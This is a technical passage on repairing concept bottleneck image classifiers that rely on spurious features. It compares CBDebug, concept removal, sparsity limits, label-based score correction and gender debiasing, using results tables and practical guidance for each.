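Enouen and Galhotra used four datasets. Besides Waterbirds, they used a version of MetaShift where the label is cat or dog and the misleading attribute is whether the scene is indoors. In CelebA, the label is blonde or dark hair and the misleading attribute is gender. ISIC contains benign and malignant skin lesions, with seven misleading features such as rulers and ink markings. The table gives results for the post-hoc CBM, whose backbone and concept layer stay fixed while the final layer is retrained. Figures are worst-group accuracy, except for ISIC, where they are AUROC multiplied by 100.

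| Method | Waterbirds, people | Waterbirds, GPT | MetaShift, people | MetaShift, GPT | CelebA, GPT | ISIC, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 | 25.8 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
| Removal alone | 13.9 | 2.5 | 73.9 | 79.6 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 38.0 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 22.2 | 37.7 |
| Reweighting only | 55.6 | 61.9 | 87.3 | 84.1 | 53.3 | 52.6 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 58.3 | 89.3 | 87.5 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

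Removing concepts without retraining lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group in every dataset except ISIC. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc CBM used so few concepts, roughly 10 to 30, that it left out useful ones and relied on the shortcut. Loss of balance between the classes probably contributed too, because the constants in the final layer were fitted together with the weights that the edit removes. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9%. With two classes, reversing every prediction would have given about 80% accuracy, so the edited model was probably putting most people in the wrong class by default. Anyone who edits the weights should at least refit the constants.

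Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from reweighting, and adding the blended images lowers the result slightly. On MetaShift and ISIC, the full method does best. The ISIC result means little in practice, since an AUROC of 58.0 is close to guessing and the original model ranked malignant and benign lesions worse than chance. CBDebug also lowers average accuracy on CelebA, to 68.7%.

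The results vary a lot from run to run. When people flagged the concepts, CBDebug's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16.2 points over the six sessions. A builder who retrains once could get anywhere from about 35% to about 70%.

People and GPT-3.5 were about equally good at flagging concepts to remove. GPT's flags gave a better result on Waterbirds and a worse one on MetaShift, but both differences were well within the variation between sessions. GPT flagged more concepts on average than people did. People's average agreement on the text concepts was only 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net's image patches. It is easier to see that a patch shows bamboo than to decide whether a word matters to the label.

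### Standard robustness methods and what remains in the explanation

Methods for ordinary networks can also reduce reliance on a shortcut without labels for the background. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a second model with extra weight on the images the first model got wrong. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives extra weight to images the biased model fits poorly. Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug with both, but only on PIP-Net.

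| Method, PIP-Net | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Removal alone | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| JTT | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| LfF | 75.4% | 56.0% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% |

CBDebug is ahead of LfF by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on MetaShift, both less than one standard deviation of its own results. Its clearer advantage is that a user can choose to keep a concept such as snow if it will remain reliable where the model is used. There is no comparison with LfF for a bottleneck based on CLIP. On Waterbirds, even the better of CBDebug's results for post-hoc CBM (58.3%) is far below the 83.2% that Kim and colleagues reached, although the backbones and vocabularies differ.

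The retrained models' concepts look better on Waterbirds than on other datasets. The original model's top concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "sea" and "harbor". After ordinary retraining, they included "water". After CBDebug, the top five all described birds, and "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak" ranked highest. But Kim and colleagues found that a post-hoc CBM's scores for bird attributes can reveal the background, so an anatomical concept name doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the water.

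On CelebA, CBDebug replaced "male face" as a sign of dark hair with "dark color", a clear improvement, but the top five concepts also included "granite", "mirror" and "house". The top concepts for blonde hair included both "less visible roots" and "more visible roots". These can't both describe the same hair, so their scores probably respond to something the phrases share. Reweighting changes which concepts the final layer uses but can't correct what their scores measure.

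CBDebug also applies each flag to the whole task, so it can't mark "a kitchen" as irrelevant to peppers but relevant to kitchens. Editing the concept's weight for a single class can make that distinction.

### Limiting the number of concepts per class

A limit on the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class, targets leakage. The final layer then has fewer scores from which to piece together information that their names don't describe. Srivastava and colleagues reach a chosen NEC by varying the penalty on the final layer's weights $W_F$. The training objective is

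$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W_F\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert W_F\rVert_1\right].$$

The second term in the brackets sets weights to exactly zero. A weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the label loss at a rate above $\lambda\alpha$, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer concepts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a largest penalty $\lambda_{\max}$ that gives a very sparse layer.
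2. Train the layer with 50 penalties between $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\max}/500$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each penalty is then about 12% weaker than the one before.
3. Keep the layer whose NEC is closest to the target.
4. Set its smallest weights to zero until the NEC matches the target.

The NEC limits the average number of non-zero weights per class. With an NEC of 5, most classes in the bird model had about five, but a few had more.

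The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. The last column uses a ResNet-18 backbone trained on the bird dataset, and the others use a version of CLIP.

| Model | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-100, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | Birds, CLIP | Birds, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 67.55% | 29.52% | 18.04% | 25.37% | 68.91% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05% | 56.52% | 52.88% | 31.35% | 53.51% |
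| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 24.27% | 41.97% | not possible |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 59.74% | 60.38% | 75.79% |

Random concepts do well on birds only with the ResNet-18. Both bird columns use the same photographs and 512 random directions, but the random model's accuracy falls by 43.5 points when CLIP replaces the ResNet. The difference must therefore come from the backbone, not the dataset. The ResNet-18 had already learned to tell these 200 species apart and reached 76.70% accuracy without a bottleneck.

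A rough calculation shows why five random directions are then enough. A network trained to classify tends to give all images of a class similar features, so images of the same species score about the same on any given direction. If every species is equally likely to rank first or last on each direction, a given species has the highest average score on about 2.6 of the 512 directions (512/200) and the lowest on another 2.6. A sparse final layer can pick out these five or so directions for each species. CLIP's features vary more within a species, so a species' extreme average score identifies individual photographs of it less reliably.

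This doesn't explain why Label-free CBM does worse than random directions with the same backbone. One possible reason is that bird phrases such as "a yellow head" and "yellow or orange plumage" overlap heavily, so their scores point in fewer distinct directions. A builder whose backbone has already learned the task can't rely on a low NEC to prevent leakage. Training a random layer on the same backbone would show how much accuracy the named concepts add. VLG-CBM needs the harder comparison with random words, because its labels depend on the class of each image.

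A looser limit provides much less protection. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Label-free CBM beats random concepts by 19 points at an NEC of 5, but by only about six points when Srivastava and colleagues average accuracy over NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The mean gap for the other five values is therefore about three points. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) adopts NEC to compare methods fairly but sets it near 30, where one can infer little from similar accuracy about the quality of the concepts.

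Another problem with NEC is that it limits the total number of concepts a model can use when there are few classes. With an NEC of 5, a model for ten classes can use at most 50 different concepts, and a model for the two-class Waterbirds dataset can use at most ten. De Santis and colleagues therefore propose counting contributions instead of weights. Their measure, the number of contributing concepts, is the average number of concepts needed to account for a chosen share of a decision, such as 95%. A model can then have a large vocabulary and still use only a few concepts for each image.

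Neither limit makes the remaining concepts correct. When Srivastava and colleagues restricted the older models to an NEC of 5, the explanations became shorter, but some were still wrong or useless. One of LaBo's top reasons was "NOT sometimes called the 'sea sparrow' due to its black and white plumage". The limit also did not remove the effect of the background. Moving the birds to new backgrounds lowered VLG-CBM's accuracy from 75.79% to 69.83%, and the standard network's from 76.70% to the same 69.83%.

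### Correcting CLIP's scores with a few labelled images

When the score itself is wrong, a small set of human labels can help more than changes to the final layer. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept CLIP fixed and added a trainable correction to its concept scores:

$$C(x) = E_I(x)\,E_T(T)^{\top} + \mathrm{LN}\big(E_I^{*}(x)\big)\,W.$$

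The first term contains the usual CLIP scores for the vocabulary $T$. In the second, $E_I^*(x)$ is the average of the image patch features, LN normalises it, and $W$ is the new layer. Training minimises the sum of three losses. One rewards correct class labels, and another pulls the concept scores towards the human labels on the images that have them. The third, a contrastive loss, makes concept scores similar for images from the same class and dissimilar for images from different classes, which spreads the few labels to the unlabelled images.

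| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, corrected | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 312 concepts | 9 | 24.43% | 63.53% | 75.84% | 81.45% |
| RIVAL, 18 concepts | 8 | 58.85% | 77.48% | 95.63% | 98.47% |
| AwA2 (animals), 85 concepts | 10 | 49.02% | 81.13% | 90.14% | 93.20% |

The gains are large, but the amount of labelling differs greatly between datasets. Labelling eight images for each of RIVAL's ten classes, with 18 concepts per image, takes 1,440 yes-or-no judgements, while labelling nine images for each of 200 bird species, with 312 concepts per image, takes 561,600. On white blood cells, where Selvaraj and colleagues used half of the available labels, accuracy on the cell attributes rose from 42.56% to 64.19%.

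The 24% concept accuracy on the birds may be the share of a bird's true attributes among those with the highest scores. It probably isn't the share of correct yes-or-no answers, because always answering "absent" would score far higher.

The contrastive loss also pushes the model to give all tiger cats the same score for "tail", even those whose tails are hidden. This helps the model learn what is typical of a class but makes it harder to detect what is visible in a particular image. In an example from the animal dataset, "fast", "strong" and "smelly" were among the highest corrected scores for a chimpanzee. All three may be true of chimpanzees, and the higher concept accuracy includes such answers as correct. To reduce hallucinations, a builder should choose labelled images that show the class both with and without the concept, and reduce or drop the contrastive loss if it erases the difference.

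Later work has also tried to reduce the number of labels needed. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) trains on human concept labels for some of the medical images and model-generated labels for the rest, and was tested with 10% and 40% of the images labelled. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the relations between concepts to handle missing labels, and was tested with as few as 3% of the labels. In that experiment, however, CLIP supplied both the training labels and the "true" values for testing, so the test measures how well a model recovers CLIP's labels, including the wrong ones.

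### Reducing gender bias

Gender is a difficult case for concept removal because many objects in photographs correlate with it. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) used 20,792 images of people performing 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling, and wanted the model to recognise the activity without exaggerating its link with gender. To measure this bias amplification, they trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicted. From its success rate, they subtracted the success rate of guessing from the true activities, after adding enough random errors to those activities to match the model's performance. A score of zero means that the model adds no gender information beyond what the dataset already contains.

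To find biased concepts, Tong and colleagues trained the bottleneck to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. These included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". When they removed the most biased concepts and retrained the model, bias didn't improve. They suggest that the new model used gender information in the remaining concepts, much as the model in the invented example used "umbrella". Setting the activations of 50 concepts to zero in the original model, without retraining, lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6.

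Two other repairs worked better. A top-$k$ filter keeps the $k$ highest concept activations for each image and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 30$, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% for a model whose sparse weights left 31 contributions on average. Adversarial debiasing trains a second classifier to predict gender from the model's output and penalises the model when that classifier succeeds.

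| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | With adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on CLIP's image features | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% / 7.21% |
| Bottleneck with sparse weights | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% / 6.87% |
| Bottleneck with top-$k$ filter | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% / 6.29% |

Tong and colleagues describe their best result as a 28% reduction in bias relative to the classifier on image features (6.29% against 8.68%). Relative to the same bottleneck before debiasing, the reduction is 20%. Accuracy came close to that of the image-feature classifier only for large $k$, so the bottleneck in the last row probably keeps hundreds of activations per image, which would make its explanations long.

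Unlike the filter, adversarial debiasing needs a gender label for each training image. Neither method changes what the concept scores mean. Some of the weights that changed most for "frying" after debiasing belonged to concepts unrelated to frying, so a lower bias score doesn't make the explanation easier to believe.

### Choosing a repair

The choice depends on the fault that the tests found.

| Fault | First repair to try | What it needs |
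|---|---|---|
| The phrase describes nothing visible | Delete it and retrain the final layer | Nothing further |
| The score is high when the concept is absent | Correct the scores with human labels, or use better surrogate labels or grounding | Images of the same class with and without the concept |
| The concept is visible but irrelevant to every class | Flag it with all related concepts, then reweight and retrain | Reliable scores for the flagged concepts |
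| The concept is irrelevant to one class only | Set its weight to zero for that class and refit the constants | Test images of that class without the concept |
| The scores leak the label | Limit the concepts per class or per image | A random layer on the same backbone for comparison |
| The output reveals a protected attribute | Adversarial debiasing | A label for that attribute on each training image |

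If a model has several faults, the builder should correct the concept scores before reweighting, because CBDebug relies on the activations of the flagged concepts to show accurately what is in the image. Suppose "beach" has a high activation on photographs of gulls whether or not they show a beach. Reweighting would then reduce the influence of the photographs that look most like gulls, so the model would lose good evidence about the bird while the real background kept its effect. Comparing the "beach" activation with human labels for about 100 gull photographs would reveal this problem before retraining.

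New training photographs are better than any weighting scheme if the builder can get them. Weights can't help when a combination never occurs in the training data, such as a table without a dog in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' scenarios. When a combination is rare, weights make the model depend heavily on a handful of images.

After the repair, the builder should repeat the earlier tests on images that were not used to choose the repair. The final layer may now rely on concepts that nobody has checked, so the comparison with human labels has to cover the new top concepts. The builder should also measure worst-group accuracy over several training runs, given how much it varied for CBDebug.

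After the repair, the builder should test for leakage. Debole and colleagues mention a simpler version of their measure, from earlier work, that uses only the scores of concepts known to be irrelevant to the label. If the repair changed only the final layer, this version will give the same result as before, because the concept scores haven't changed. In that case, the builder should test the output instead, by training a small classifier on images of a single class to guess the background from the model's class totals. If the classifier is right clearly more often than it would be by always guessing the more common background, the model's predictions still carry information about the background.

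Finally, someone should check whether other spurious concepts have replaced the removed ones in the retrained model's explanations. When Enouen and Galhotra removed the flagged concepts from their model of cats and dogs and retrained it in the ordinary way, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" among the top concepts for cats.
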